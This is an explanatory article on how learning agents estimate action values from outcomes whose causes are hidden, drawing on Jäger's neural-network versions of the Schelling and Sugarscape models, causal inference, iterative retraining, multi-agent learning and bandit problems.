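# Learning a hidden utility function from observed outcomes

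## What an agent can learn from its results when their causes are hidden

Learning a hidden utility function from observed outcomes is a problem in machine learning, economics and the simulation of social systems. An agent acts and receives a number that measures how well it did, but it is not told what produced that number. It tries to work out from many such numbers which actions lead to good results.

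Jäger and Reisinger (2021), in *Can We Replicate Real Human Behaviour Using Artificial Neural Networks?*, built agents of this kind. Each holds 20 monetary units and decides how many to put into a common pot, which the simulation multiplies and shares out equally. Before deciding, the agent is told the others' average contribution. Afterwards it receives one number, which can depend on its own earnings, the others' earnings and how evenly the money was distributed.

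The agent never receives the formula and could not evaluate it anyway, because an average doesn't show how contributions are spread. Suppose an agent puts 10 units into a pot that is multiplied by 1.4 and shared by a group of four. If the other three also put in 10 each, everyone ends with 24. If they put in 0, 10 and 20, their average is still 10 and the agent still ends with 24, but the others end with 34, 24 and 14. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 for the first group and about 0.16 for the second. An agent whose formula rewards equality gets a lower number in the second group and cannot tell why.

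These agents belong to an agent-based model, a simulation of many individual decision-makers whose interactions produce the behaviour of the whole. A modeller normally has to specify what the agents sense, what they want and what rules they follow. *Replacing Rules by Neural Networks* (Jäger, 2019) argues that the rules are the hard part because they rest on psychological or economic assumptions that are difficult to back up. In chess, for example, the goal is much easier to state than rules for choosing good moves. Jäger therefore gave the agents a goal and used a neural network to learn what they should do given what they sense.

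The agent's *utility function* $U$ is the rule that turns a situation and an action into a number that measures how good the result is for the agent. After acting, the agent receives one value of this function, the *outcome*, but does not see the function itself. The *observation* $o$ is the part of the situation that the agent sees before it chooses an action $a$. Here, it is the others' average contribution. A *hidden variable* $h$ is something that affects the outcome but that the agent does not see, such as the spread of those contributions. The outcome is then $U(o, h, a)$. The agent stores $o$, $a$ and the outcome together as one *experience*, and uses its experiences to estimate *action values*, the outcomes it expects from each action given its observation.

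### Fitting the network

Estimating action values is a regression problem, which means fitting a function that predicts a number from inputs. The function here is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. In Jäger and Reisinger's simulation, each agent has its own network, with one layer of 100 units between input and output, and trains it on its own experiences.

The model takes an observation and an action and predicts an outcome. For each experience, the training program subtracts the prediction from the outcome the agent received and squares the difference, so that errors in either direction count and large errors count most. It averages the squares, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that average, and changes the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats these steps until further rounds bring little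 improvement or the predictions are accurate enough.

### What the regression converges on

Suppose the agent had unlimited experiences and a network flexible enough to represent any function $f(o,a)$. The function with the lowest average squared error is then the conditional mean, the average outcome over all experiences that share the same observation and action:

$$m(o,a) = E[U \mid o,a] = \sum_h U(o,h,a)\,P(h \mid o,a)$$

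To see why, split the prediction error into two pieces, $U - f = (U - m) + (m - f)$. Squaring and averaging gives

$$E[(U-f)^2] = E[(U-m)^2] + E[(m-f)^2] + 2\,E[(U-m)(m-f)]$$

The product at the end is zero because, when $o$ and $a$ are fixed, $m - f$ is a constant and $U - m$ averages to zero, since $m$ is defined as the average of $U$ in those cases. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) gives the full algebra. That leaves a sum of two squares. The network can reduce $E[(m-f)^2]$ to zero by setting $f = m$, but it cannot change $E[(U-m)^2]$, which does not contain $f$. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) calls these the reducible and the irreducible error.

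The irreducible part is the variance of the outcome once observation and action are fixed. Statisticians usually call this noise, but in this problem it need not be random. If $h$ fully determines the outcome, the variance comes entirely from changes in $h$ that the agent can't observe.

For example, suppose action A yields a utility of 10 if $h = 1$ and 0 otherwise, while action B always yields 4. Half the time $h = 1$, and nothing the agent sees before choosing gives it information about $h$. The conditional mean is 5 for A and 4 for B, so the trained agent chooses A. Its prediction of 5 for A is always off by 5, which gives an average squared error of 25. Predicting 4 would give 26, and predicting 10 would give 50. No prediction has an average squared error below 25, however many experiences the agent learns from.

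More experience improves the agent's estimate of the mean. After 25 random trials of A, there is still about an 11 per cent chance that the average falls below 4 and the agent wrongly prefers B. After 100 trials, the chance is under 2 per cent. The agent can therefore become nearly certain that A is worth 5 on average without getting any better at predicting whether the next trial will pay 10 or nothing.

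The agent still maximizes its next outcome, on average, by choosing the action with the highest mean. Any other way of choosing, including a random mixture, earns a weighted average of the action values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) states the same rule for the general case: an optimal policy puts probability only on actions with the largest conditional expected reward. An agent that could see $h$ would choose A when it pays 10 and B otherwise, and would average 7. Without seeing $h$, the agent averages 2 units less, and only a better observation can recover the difference.

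The agent has also learned much less than its utility function. An action that always yielded 5 would have the same conditional mean as A, and so would one that yielded 8 or 2 with equal chance, so the regression ends at the same number for all three.

### How much depends on squared error

*DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) explains a textbook justification for squared error that assumes bell-shaped noise. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the conditional mean even without that assumption, including when payoffs are either 10 or nothing. How close a real network gets to that mean varies, because its data are finite and its training is imperfect.

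*Start Classifying* (2026) isolates this practical side in networks that predict whether a language model's attempt at a problem will succeed. The outcome is 0 or 1, so its conditional mean is the probability of success. Squared error is a valid way to estimate that probability, but training a network to spread probability over 101 bins, and using the mean of that distribution as the prediction, estimated it more accurately and raised the language model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.88 to 18.74.

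Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* that the average absolute gap between predicted and true action values is a better guide than the average squared gap to how much an agent loses by acting on its predictions. They also find that cross-entropy losses, used for classification, are better aligned with the absolute gap. The outcomes themselves should not be fitted by absolute error, because that recovers their median instead of their average. If $h = 1$ in 45 per cent of cases, A is worth 4.5 on average and beats B, but its median payoff is 0.

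### When the hidden variable shifts

The probabilities $P(h \mid o,a)$ inside the conditional mean come from the situation that produced the data. Suppose $h$ records what the other agents are doing, and they change their behaviour so that $h = 1$ only 30 per cent of the time. A now yields 3 on average and B yields 4, but the trained network still outputs 5 for A, so the agent keeps choosing A.

The agent's utility function has not changed, and A still yields 10 when $h = 1$. Had the agent learned that rule and the new frequency of $h$, it could have computed A's new value without another trial. Liao and colleagues develop a version of this correction for cases where someone recorded the extra variable. One dataset supplies the payoff rule given that variable, another supplies how often the variable takes each value in the new setting, and combining them gives the correct action values. An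 agent for which $h$ was always hidden has only the average payoff of 5 and cannot separate that average into the payoffs and frequencies behind it.

Liao and colleagues also distinguish this failure from a milder one, in which only the mix of observations changes. The best action for each observation then stays the same, though the agent may have little data on observations that used to be rare. The best action can change, however, if the distribution of outcomes for a given observation and action changes. A shift in a hidden variable causes this more damaging kind of change, and the agent sees the same action, taken after the same observation, start to produce different outcomes for no apparent reason.

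This is normal when several agents are learning. Each agent's policy is hidden from the others, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) notes that the same action in the same observed state can then yield different reward distributions as the others learn. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design in Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025), a study of optical chip design, describes learners that regress a shared payoff on their own action alone. Such a learner cannot distinguish the other agents' moves from noise, and old experiences bias its estimate once those agents behave differently. In the A/B example, equal numbers of old and new trials of A would average 4, the same as B, although the two were never equal. The paper's remedy is to keep only a small store of recent experiences, which reduces the bias but leaves fewer data to average.

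### Why the actions should be random

The conditional mean has a second weakness, and it can mislead the agent even when the world stands still. The formula weights each value of $h$ by $P(h \mid o,a)$, how often that value occurred *among the cases in which someone took action $a$*. An agent deciding what to do needs to know what would happen if it took $a$ now, whatever the hidden variable happens to be. When $h$ is settled before the action, the right weights are $P(h \mid o)$:

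$$E[U \mid o, \mathrm{do}(a)] = \sum_h U(o,h,a)\,P(h \mid o)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an action that somebody imposes, as opposed to one that somebody merely observes.

Suppose $h = 1$ still occurs 30 per cent of the time, but the agent learns from the records of an insider who sees $h$. The insider picks A nine times in ten when $h = 1$ and one time in ten otherwise. Among the recorded choices of A, $h$ was 1 in 79 per cent of cases, so a perfect regression would estimate the value of A at 7.9. An agent that acts on this estimate without seeing $h$ gets 3 on average. More data of the same kind would make the agent more confident in the wrong value. Economists and statisticians call a variable like $h$, which affects both the choice and the result, a confounder.

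If a coin flip picks the action, $h$ cannot influence the choice. Then $P(h \mid o,a) = P(h \mid o)$, the two formulas are the same, and the fitted mean is the effect of acting. Medical trials assign treatments at random for the same reason. The experimenter need not measure the confounder or even know that it exists (*A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, 2024), so randomizing also works for an agent that cannot observe $h$.

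*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which observational and experimental data are both accurate but disagree. A casino's slot machines stand in pairs and sense whether the gambler is drunk and which machine is blinking. Both factors influence the gambler's choice without the gambler noticing, and the casino has set the machines to pay out less often on the choice they lead to. An observer on the casino floor sees gamblers win 15 per cent of the time on either machine. When inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random, the win rate on either machine is 30 per cent, the legal minimum.

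An agent that observes nothing can win at most 30 per cent of the time, and the standard learning algorithms that Bareinboim and colleagues tried did no better than guessing. A gambler who notices which machine they are about to play, and then plays the other one, wins 45 per cent of the time. The gambler's inclination carries information about the hidden variables, so an agent can do better by treating it as part of the observation. The rule "choose the highest mean" is sound, but the standard algorithms applied it without this information.

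The image-sharing company Pinterest uses random actions this way in a live product. Zhou, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, describe a system that decides, for each visit to the home page, how heavily to weight two kinds of predicted engagement when ranking images. There are 49 combinations of weights. On up to 1.25 per cent of requests the system picks a combination uniformly at random and logs what the user then does. A network fits the expected result of each combination by squared error, given the user's profile, history and device, and elsewhere the system chooses the combination with the highest predicted value. (The team tried a cross-entropy loss too and saw no gain.)

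In a live test, the learned policy raised the number of saved images by 0.12 per cent over the existing settings. Giving everyone the policy's average weights lowered it by 0.24 per cent. The differences are small, but they show that the benefit came from varying the policy's conditional mean with the observation.

Randomising an agent's own action breaks the link between that action and $h$, but it does not ensure that $h$ is as common in training as it will be later. In the Graz simulations, every agent moves at random while gathering experiences. Each one therefore learns what its actions are worth among others who behave randomly, and some situations that matter later may rarely occur. This is a form of sampling bias, error that arises because the experiences do not represent the situations or actions that matter later. For many systems, Jäger and Reisinger propose iterative retraining,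 in which the agents gather new experiences with their trained networks, train again and repeat.

### One step or many

All of this is a special case of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. A hidden utility function is normal in this field. In *Learning from zero*, a model of a consumer who learns how much to save, Shi (2022) describes the field's central assumption: the agent does not know the form of its reward function and discovers its preferences by trying options.

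Action values in the sense used so far cover a single step. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, class this as the "contextual bandit", a decision problem with a horizon of one, in which the action value is just the expected reward given the situation and the action. Reinforcement learning more often concerns long-run values, which add up later rewards as well:

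$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{\,t-1} U_t \;\Big|\; s_1 = s,\ a_1 = a\Big]$$

Here $s$ is the full state of the environment, $\pi$ is the policy the agent follows afterwards, and the discount factor $\gamma$ ($0 \le \gamma < 1$) sets how much later rewards count. Only the next outcome counts when $\gamma = 0$, while the agent looks roughly ten decisions ahead when $\gamma = 0.9$.

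The two kinds of value can recommend different actions. Suppose the earlier case, where A is worth 5 and B is worth 4, has a second round. If the agent played A first, the others become wary and $h = 1$ only 10 per cent of the time, so its best second move is B, worth 4. If it played B first, they relax and $h = 1$ 70 per cent of the time, so A is worth 7. The one-step learner opens with A and collects 9 over the two rounds, whereas opening with B would bring 11. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in Pinterest's system, which optimises the current request and does not model whether the user comes back.

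Hidden variables also cause more error over many steps. An agent learning long-run reward usually fits its network to the reward it received plus its own estimate of future reward, so errors in one estimate carry into others. When it sees only part of the state, the estimates it converges on can depend on how it explored. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) reviews proofs that such learning converges if the hidden state behaves regularly enough during exploration, and notes that the earliest of these results left open what the limit means. Memory helps, and Gazi and colleagues observe that an agent could in principle treat its entire history as the state, though that history quickly becomes too large to use.

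An agent that learns from outcomes observes the utility of each one as a number and can choose which actions to try. Inverse reinforcement learning, which has neither advantage, infers a utility function from the behaviour of someone who is presumably pursuing it. A reward model trained on comparisons learns from people's judgments of which of two results is better. The table lists the information available to each method.

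| Learner | What it sees | What it does not see | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome learner | Its observation, its own action, and the outcome of that action | The hidden variable, the rule behind the outcome, and the outcomes of actions it did not take | The average outcome of each action |
| Observer of behaviour | The situations another agent faced and the actions it chose | The outcomes that agent received, and any private information it acted on | A utility function that would explain the choices |
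| Learner from comparisons | Pairs of results and which one a person judged better | The person's reasons, and any number for how much better | A score that ranks results as the person did |

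## Schelling and Sugarscape: agents trained on random moves

Jäger first tried this method on a model well known to social scientists, which the economist Thomas Schelling published around 1970. Members of two groups live on a grid, and anyone with too many neighbours from the other group moves away. The modeller sets the threshold for "too many", which affects how strongly the groups separate. In *Replacing Rules by Neural Networks*, Jäger left the threshold out. The agents instead received a score for their neighbourhood and had to learn from trial moves when to leave.

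### From random moves to trained behaviour

Training begins with an experience phase. On its turn, an agent records what it senses and then acts at random. The program computes the agent's score before and after, and labels the action good if the score rose and bad otherwise. The stored experience contains this label instead of the outcome.

A neural network then learns to classify actions. Given what an agent senses and an action it might take, the network outputs a degree of certainty that the action is good. Training stops when the share of correct classifications stops rising, even if that share is only 60 per cent. Jäger wants agents to make realistic decisions, including mistakes, and contrasts this goal with reinforcement learning, which aims for the best possible behaviour.

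In the application phase, the agents start from new positions. On each turn, an agent runs every available action through the network and takes the one with the highest certainty.

For the Schelling test, the score of an agent in column $i$ and row $j$ is

$$S_{ij} = -1 + \sum_{dx=-1}^{1}\ \sum_{dy=-1}^{1} G_{ij}\,G_{(i+dx)(j+dy)}$$

where $G$ is 1 for a cell with a member of one group, $-1$ for a member of the other and 0 for an empty cell. Each neighbour from the agent's own group therefore adds a point and each neighbour from the other group takes one away. The sum also counts the agent as its own neighbour, and the $-1$ at the front corrects for that. An agent with three neighbours of its own group and one of the other scores 2, and the highest possible score is 8.

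Each agent sees which group it belongs to and the eight cells around it. It can stay or jump to a random free cell. The program collected 200,000 experiences from 200 agents acting at random for 1,000 steps. At the start of the application phase, the scores formed a bell curve around 0. After 100 steps with the trained network, they tended towards 8, and the two groups had gathered in connected blocks.

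The segregation is less surprising than it may look, because Jäger's agents score highest when all eight neighbours belong to their own group. Schelling's agents separated even though they could be content in a mixed area. The comparison with Schelling is also made by eye, without measuring segregation or running the original rule. Still, Jäger's agents learned the right behaviour without knowing what any of their inputs meant.

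### Judging a cell the agent cannot see

An agent sees everything that determines the score of its current cell but nothing about the cell it would jump to. Because the destination is hidden, all the network can learn about jumping is how often a random free cell scores higher than a cell like the current one under the training conditions.

The table shows the calculated chance that a jump raises the score, assuming that 20 per cent of the cells are empty and the agents are scattered at random. It covers two groups of equal size and a majority three times as large as the minority.

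| Present score | Equal groups | Majority agent | Minority agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 92% | almost 100% | 53% |
| −3 | 84% | 99% | 36% |
| −1 | 58% | 94% | 12% |
| 0 | 42% | 88% | 6% |
| 2 | 16% | 64% | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 47% | under 1% |

It is unclear how the agents use these odds. Staying put never raises the score, so the labelling rule always counts it as bad. An agent that always took the action most likely to be good would almost never stop moving. Jäger's agents did settle, so the program presumably handled ties differently. The most natural reading is that an agent jumps when a jump is more likely than not to help.

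On that reading, when the two groups are the same size, agents leave any cell with a negative score and stay in any cell that scores 0 or above. This is a Schelling rule with a threshold of one half, where an agent leaves if the other group outnumbers its own among its neighbors. The threshold follows from the odds in a randomly mixed grid and was not written into the program.

The threshold depends on the mix of colours in training. Jäger trained a population with many blue agents and few red ones, then put the trained agents into groups of equal size. The blue agents settled only in cells with very high scores and packed closely together, while the red agents accepted low scores even though they could now find better cells. The table shows the same pattern: a majority agent leaves a cell that scores 2, and a minority agent stays in one that scores −3. After the switch, both colours face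 the odds for equal groups, but their networks still output the odds from training. Jäger points out that an agent could judge whether a jump was worth it from the overall density of each colour, but agents do not perceive this density.

A few blue agents also ended up surrounded by red ones and failed to leave. Blue agents had never been in this situation in training, so the network had no examples to learn from.

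Jäger also limited what the agents could sense during training. Agents that saw only their left and right neighbours in training later formed horizontal lines, even though they could then see all eight neighbours. They tended to ignore the other six inputs, which had never been connected with the score. When red agents trained with left and right neighbours and blue agents with those above and below, the red agents formed horizontal lines and the blue agents vertical ones. The overall score was higher than when all the agents formed horizontal lines.

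### What a good/bad label discards

Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of raising the score by 1 and a 40 per cent chance of lowering it by 10. The classifier rates it at 0.6, the share of its labels that are good, but its average effect is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 10 = -3.4$. Another action raises the score by 5 half the time and otherwise changes nothing. The classifier rates it lower, at 0.5, although its average effect is +2.5. A network that predicted the average change in score would rank the two actions correctly.

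Jäger chose labels because regression assumes that agents have a quantitative grasp of their own utility, which is hard to justify in many systems. A person may know that a move made things better without knowing by how much. The labels also depend only on the order in which utility ranks the results, so cubing every score would not change them. For the same reason, a classifier cannot recover how strongly an agent prefers one result to another.

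This does very little harm in the Schelling grid, because gains and losses are of similar size. The two methods disagree at only one point in the table above. When a majority agent has a score of 3, regression would move it because a random cell is worth 3.2 on average, while the classifier would keep it there because a jump succeeds only 47 per cent of the time. The difference matters much more in a game where one bad result can outweigh many good ones. By the time of the public goods study, Jäger and Reisinger were using networks that predicted the utility itself.

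### States that random moves do not reach

Random moves suit the Schelling model because an agent can jump anywhere in a single move, whereas an agent in Sugarscape has to cross the grid step by step. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell built Sugarscape in the 1990s to study how wealth is distributed. *Simulation of emergence in artificial societies* (2021) sets out the rules. On each step an agent looks for the cell with the most sugar within its range of vision, moves there and eats all the sugar. It then burns sugar at its own fixed rate, and dies if it has none left. The sugar in a cell grows back by one unit per step until the cell is full. The standard layout, described in Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape*, has two rich regions whose cells hold up to 4 units, surrounded by rings of cells that hold up to 3, 2 and 1.

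Jäger (2021), in *Using Neural Networks for a Universal Framework for Agent-based Models*, replaced the rule for choosing a cell with a trained network. The paper's abstract reports satisfying results for the standard model and for a more complicated version, which required an extension of the original framework. Jäger and Reisinger later explained that Sugarscape was hard because random decisions do not lead to the important states, and that an iterative approach to learning solved the problem. Neither the abstract nor this later account quantifies how closely the trained agents matched the original ones.

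Suppose an agent has five options on each step, moving in one of four directions or staying put, and needs ten correct choices in a row to reach a rich region. Random choices produce that run about once in $5^{10}$ tries, or 9.8 million. A dataset as large as the one for the Schelling test would have about a 2 per cent chance of containing the run at least once.

An agent moving at random takes about 125 steps to drift ten cells from its starting point, and few agents survive that long. In *Creating Intelligent Agents* (Brearcliffe and Crooks, 2020), each agent starts with between 5 and 25 units of sugar and burns between 1 and 4 units per step. Without finding more sugar, even the best-supplied agent lasts only 25 steps. The data therefore contain many hungry agents on poor ground and hardly any well-fed ones on the hills, so the network has to extrapolate to the places where successful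 agents will spend most of their time.

### Iterative retraining

Jäger had sketched this solution in the 2019 paper. After the random phase and the first training, the agents start again, choose actions with their trained networks and store what happens. The networks then train on the new experiences, with or without the old ones, and the cycle repeats until the behaviour stops changing.

Each round of training lets the next one reach longer runs of correct moves. If the first round raises the chance of a correct move from one in five to one in two, ten correct moves in a row happen once in 1,024 tries. At 80 per cent, they happen about once in nine tries. The trained agents need more computing time, because an agent that consults a network takes longer to decide than one that picks at random.

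But the first round must contain some useful information. An agent that predicts only its next outcome learns nothing about a distant hill unless the cells on the way there are better than the ones behind it. Sugarscape meets this condition because its rings rise from 1 unit to 4 toward the hill. If a barren strip separated the agents from the hill, an agent trained on next outcomes would turn back at the edge, even after more rounds of the same training.

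Fitted Q-iteration addresses this problem. Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, store the situation, the action, the reward and the situation that followed, and then solve a series of regression problems. In round $k+1$ the number to predict is

$$U + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k(o', a')$$

which is the outcome plus the discounted value that the previous round's function gives to the best next action. The first round learns the value of cells with sugar, the second learns the value of cells next to them, and so on back across the barren strip. Riedmiller, in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, used a neural network for the regression and obtained good controllers on three benchmark problems from fairly few interactions. Fitted Q-iteration changes the targets from round to round and can run on a fixed set of experiences, whereas Jäger's procedure changes the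 experiences. A fixed set that contains no visits to the hill gives fitted Q-iteration no value to pass back, so a learner may need both.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is closer to Jäger's procedure. Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced it in 2011 for learners that imitate an expert. A learner trained only on the expert's path has no examples of what to do after its first mistake. In DAgger, the learner therefore acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner is retrained on these answers together with all the earlier data. Jäger's agents have no expert. They observe only how good their chosen action was, not which action would have been best, so if the network wrongly rates an option as poor, the agents may never try it again.

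### When the policy changes what an observation means

Retraining fills the gap in the data but creates a new problem if part of the situation is hidden. An agent with a new policy ends up in different hidden states, so the same observation may now correspond to a different hidden state than before.

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a small example of how hidden states can reduce an agent's reward. Two states look identical to the agent. In the first, action A earns 1 and moves the agent to the second, while B loses 1 and leaves it there. In the second, the roles of A and B are reversed. An agent that could see the state would earn 1 on every step. Without seeing it, an agent that always plays A earns 1 at most once and then loses 1 on every step, while one that chooses by coin flip averages 0.

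Iterative retraining makes the policy here switch back and forth between A and B indefinitely. In the random phase the agent spends half its time in each state, so A and B both average 0. Suppose the first network favours A by chance, and the agent now plays A 90 per cent of the time. It then spends 90 per cent of its time in the state where A loses. In the new data A averages −0.8 and B averages +0.8, so the next network prefers B. The agent switches to B and spends 90 per cent of its time in the other state, where B loses, so B now averages −0.8. Each network fits its own data correctly, but from the second round on the agent averages −0.64 per step, which is worse than the 0 it gets by moving at random.

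Singh and colleagues also worked out what Q-learning, a standard method for estimating long-run action values, converges to if the agent keeps one fixed policy $\mu$ while it learns. With $h$ for the hidden part of the state, the result is

$$Q(o,a) = \sum_h P_\mu(h \mid o,a)\Big[U(o,h,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid o,h,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(o',a')\Big]$$

When $\gamma = 0$, this is the average outcome for each observation and action. Retraining is hard because, with hidden states, the probabilities $P_\mu$ depend on how the agent behaved while gathering the data, as the subscript $\mu$ indicates, and so do the values it learns. When nothing is hidden, how the agent explored makes no difference in the long run, as long as it kept trying every action in every state.

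More recently, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, extended this result to learners that keep a summary of their past observations and are trained with a penalty that typically leads them to mix their actions. Under a fixed exploration policy, these learners also converge to values that depend on that policy. In the two-state example, choosing by coin flip beats always taking the same action, but a little memory helps far more. An agent that alternates between A and B loses at most once and then earns 1 every time. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026) finds that, even under a fixed exploration policy, Q-learning with linear functions in place of a table has no general guarantee of convergence in non-Markov settings.

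Even when retraining settles, it may settle on a policy that is not the best one. In the earlier example, A gives 10 if $h = 1$ and nothing otherwise, while B always gives 4. Suppose the other agents grow warier the more often the agent plays A, so that $h = 1$ in 90 per cent of cases if it never plays A and in 45 per cent if it always does. An agent that always plays A finds that A averages 4.5, more than B's 4, so retraining leaves its policy unchanged. If it played A only five times in nine, A would average 6.5 and the agent would average about 5.4 overall.

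Performative reinforcement learning studies environments that react to the policy in use. A policy is performatively stable if retraining it in the environment it produces leaves it unchanged. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that earlier methods all use repeated retraining to seek a stable policy, and that such a policy is suboptimal. Proofs that retraining reaches a stable policy have also needed assumptions. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the original proof relied on the condition that a small change in the policy changes the environment only a little.

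### Habits that depend on the usual route

The policy can also affect which inputs a network uses. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal. At the start, the agent sees a signal for the right goal, which it has to remember until it reaches that goal. A well-trained agent takes one route after a green signal and another after a purple one. Its location then reveals the signal, so the network can stop using the signal without any loss. When the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze that pushed the agents from one route to the other, the agents could no longer choose the right goal.

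Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. Location and goal are correlated in the data only because the agent always takes the same routes. Random moves would break the correlation, so nothing in a first experience phase would lead agents to rely on it. The risk grows when they settle on a policy and train mostly on the data it produces.

Performance depended on how much old experience the learner kept. A method that trained only on data from its current policy improved on the icy maze at first, then got worse once the agents had committed to their routes. A method that stored 100,000 past experiences kept performing optimally, but it too declined when it stored only the latest 10,000. Continuing to choose 10 per cent of actions at random fixed this. In another maze, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door, random noise was not always enough. These are toy environments,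 and the researchers leave open how common the problem is in realistic ones. The follow-up *Breaking Habits* (2025) examines a different remedy, learning how much better each action is than the policy's usual behaviour instead of learning total values.

This is a good reason to keep the experiences from the random phase during iterative retraining, although the study of optical chip design advised keeping only recent ones. Old data protect an agent from habits that its own policy creates, but they also show how the other agents used to behave. Which danger is greater depends on whether the agent's own routine or the other agents' behaviour changes more between rounds.

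### When everyone retrains at once

Jäger's agents all learn together, so every round of training changes the environment for all of them. In Sugarscape, for example, an agent alone on a hill can circle through four of the richest cells and collect 4 units of sugar per step, because each cell has had four steps to regrow. If four agents share those cells, each gets 1 unit per step. The hills are nearly empty during the random phase, so an agent that happens to reach one learns that it yields 4 units per step. After training, all the agents go to the hills, and an agent that burns 2 units per step starves there, although it would have accumulated sugar if it were alone.

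*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* calls this the moving target problem and illustrates it with rock-paper-scissors. If one player always plays rock, the other learns to play paper, but paper stops being the best answer once the first player learns too. Two players who both start with rock and retrain on each other's last round will both move to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that this instability invalidates the usual convergence guarantees for a single learner.

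The existing guarantees cover games with a helpful structure. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) mentions two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and potential games, in which a single function tracks how each player's change of policy affects that player's return. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) allow the environment of a potential game to react to the players' policies. They prove that a stable equilibrium exists if the reaction is not too sensitive, and that repeated retraining reaches one in a special case. An arbitrary agent-based model has no such guarantee, so repeated retraining may never converge in some models.

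### Learners against a fixed rule

Brearcliffe and Crooks compared several kinds of agent in a version of Sugarscape with combat. Two groups start in opposite corners of the map, and their members can gather sugar, attack and retreat. One kind of agent follows the original rule and moves to the nearest free cell with the most sugar. Two kinds use reinforcement learning. One uses Q-learning and the other uses SARSA, which updates its estimates from the action the agent takes next instead of the best one available. Another kind also follows fixed rules but evolves. When one of these agents dies, its replacement inherits its vision and its rate of burning sugar from the two richest members of the group. The researchers ran each pairing 50 times, for 20,001 steps per run.

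The fixed rule gathered the most sugar. The evolving agents came next and were the best at avoiding starvation. Q-learning did slightly better than SARSA. No method clearly won the combat. Simulations with SARSA on both sides took up to seven times as long as those with the fixed rule.

This doesn't show that learning is useless in Sugarscape, because agents with the fixed rule already knew how to find sugar, while the learners had to discover it. The learners started by moving at random, gradually relied more on their experience as they aged, and lost all of it when they died. Brearcliffe and Crooks also did not tune the learning methods, which they suggest as one possible reason for the result. Jäger's agents have an easier task because they gather their experience before the main simulation and start it with trained networks.

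The combat results also show the effect of unreached states, since learners that never met an enemy never learned to attack or retreat. What an agent learned depended on where the other group went, which the agent could not control by exploring its own area more thoroughly.

### Learning without a score

Jäger replaces rules with a utility function, which the modeller still has to supply. Morini and Terna (2020), in *A note on reinforcement learning to develop self-defined agents' behavior*, try to do without a utility function. In their cross-target method, a neural network outputs an action and a prediction of its effect. The network is trained to bring the predicted effect closer to the action's true effect, and the action closer to the one that would have produced the predicted effect.

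One agent decides how much of a good to buy and guesses how much it will spend. Suppose the price is 2, and the agent proposes to buy 3 units and guesses that it will spend 8. Three units cost 6, so training moves the spending guess towards 6. To spend 8, the agent would have to buy 4 units, so training also moves the quantity towards 4. Over a thousand such cycles with a changing price, the agent came to buy less when the price was high, although nobody had told it to save money or maximise anything. This is probably because its spending guess changes slowly, and a nearly constant budget buys fewer units at a higher price.

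Morini and Terna don't read a purpose into this, arguing that goals and plans are creations of the observer. Their other example, an agent looking for food, supports their view. The agent started at (10, 10) and headed straight for food at (0, 0), but got stuck halfway once its guesses and its actions agreed. Its direction was partly an accident of the set-up, because an untrained network's guesses about its position scatter around (0, 0), where the food was.

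The method also needs information that Jäger's agents lack. The program uses a known formula, such as price times quantity, to compute both the true effect of an action and the action that a guessed effect would require. It could compute neither target if the effect depended on something hidden. Consistency alone was also not enough for the agent to reach the food. It did so only after Morini and Terna added an external goal of cutting the remaining distance to 75 per cent of its previous value in every cycle.

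## Bandit problems: how choosing actions biases the estimates

A retrained agent uses its current estimates to decide what to try next, so an early mistake can keep it from gathering the data that would correct it. Bandit problems, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), isolate this effect. The learner has a few actions and no lasting state, so its choices don't change the rewards those actions will give later. It can try any action at any time, unlike an agent in Sugarscape, which has to travel to reach distant hills. The learner can still misjudge an action if it gives up on that action too early or learns from choices that a hidden variable influenced.

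### Dropping an option after bad luck

In the earlier example, A gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal chance, and B always gives 4. A greedy learner tries each option once and then always picks the one with the higher average. Half of these learners get 0 from A on their first try. Their average for A is then 0 and their average for B stays at 4, so they never choose A again.

The other half start with an average of 10 and keep playing A, but a few bad results can still push that average below 4, as in the sequence 10, 0, 0. This eventually happens to about half of them, so roughly three quarters of all greedy learners end up playing B permanently, even though A is worth more.

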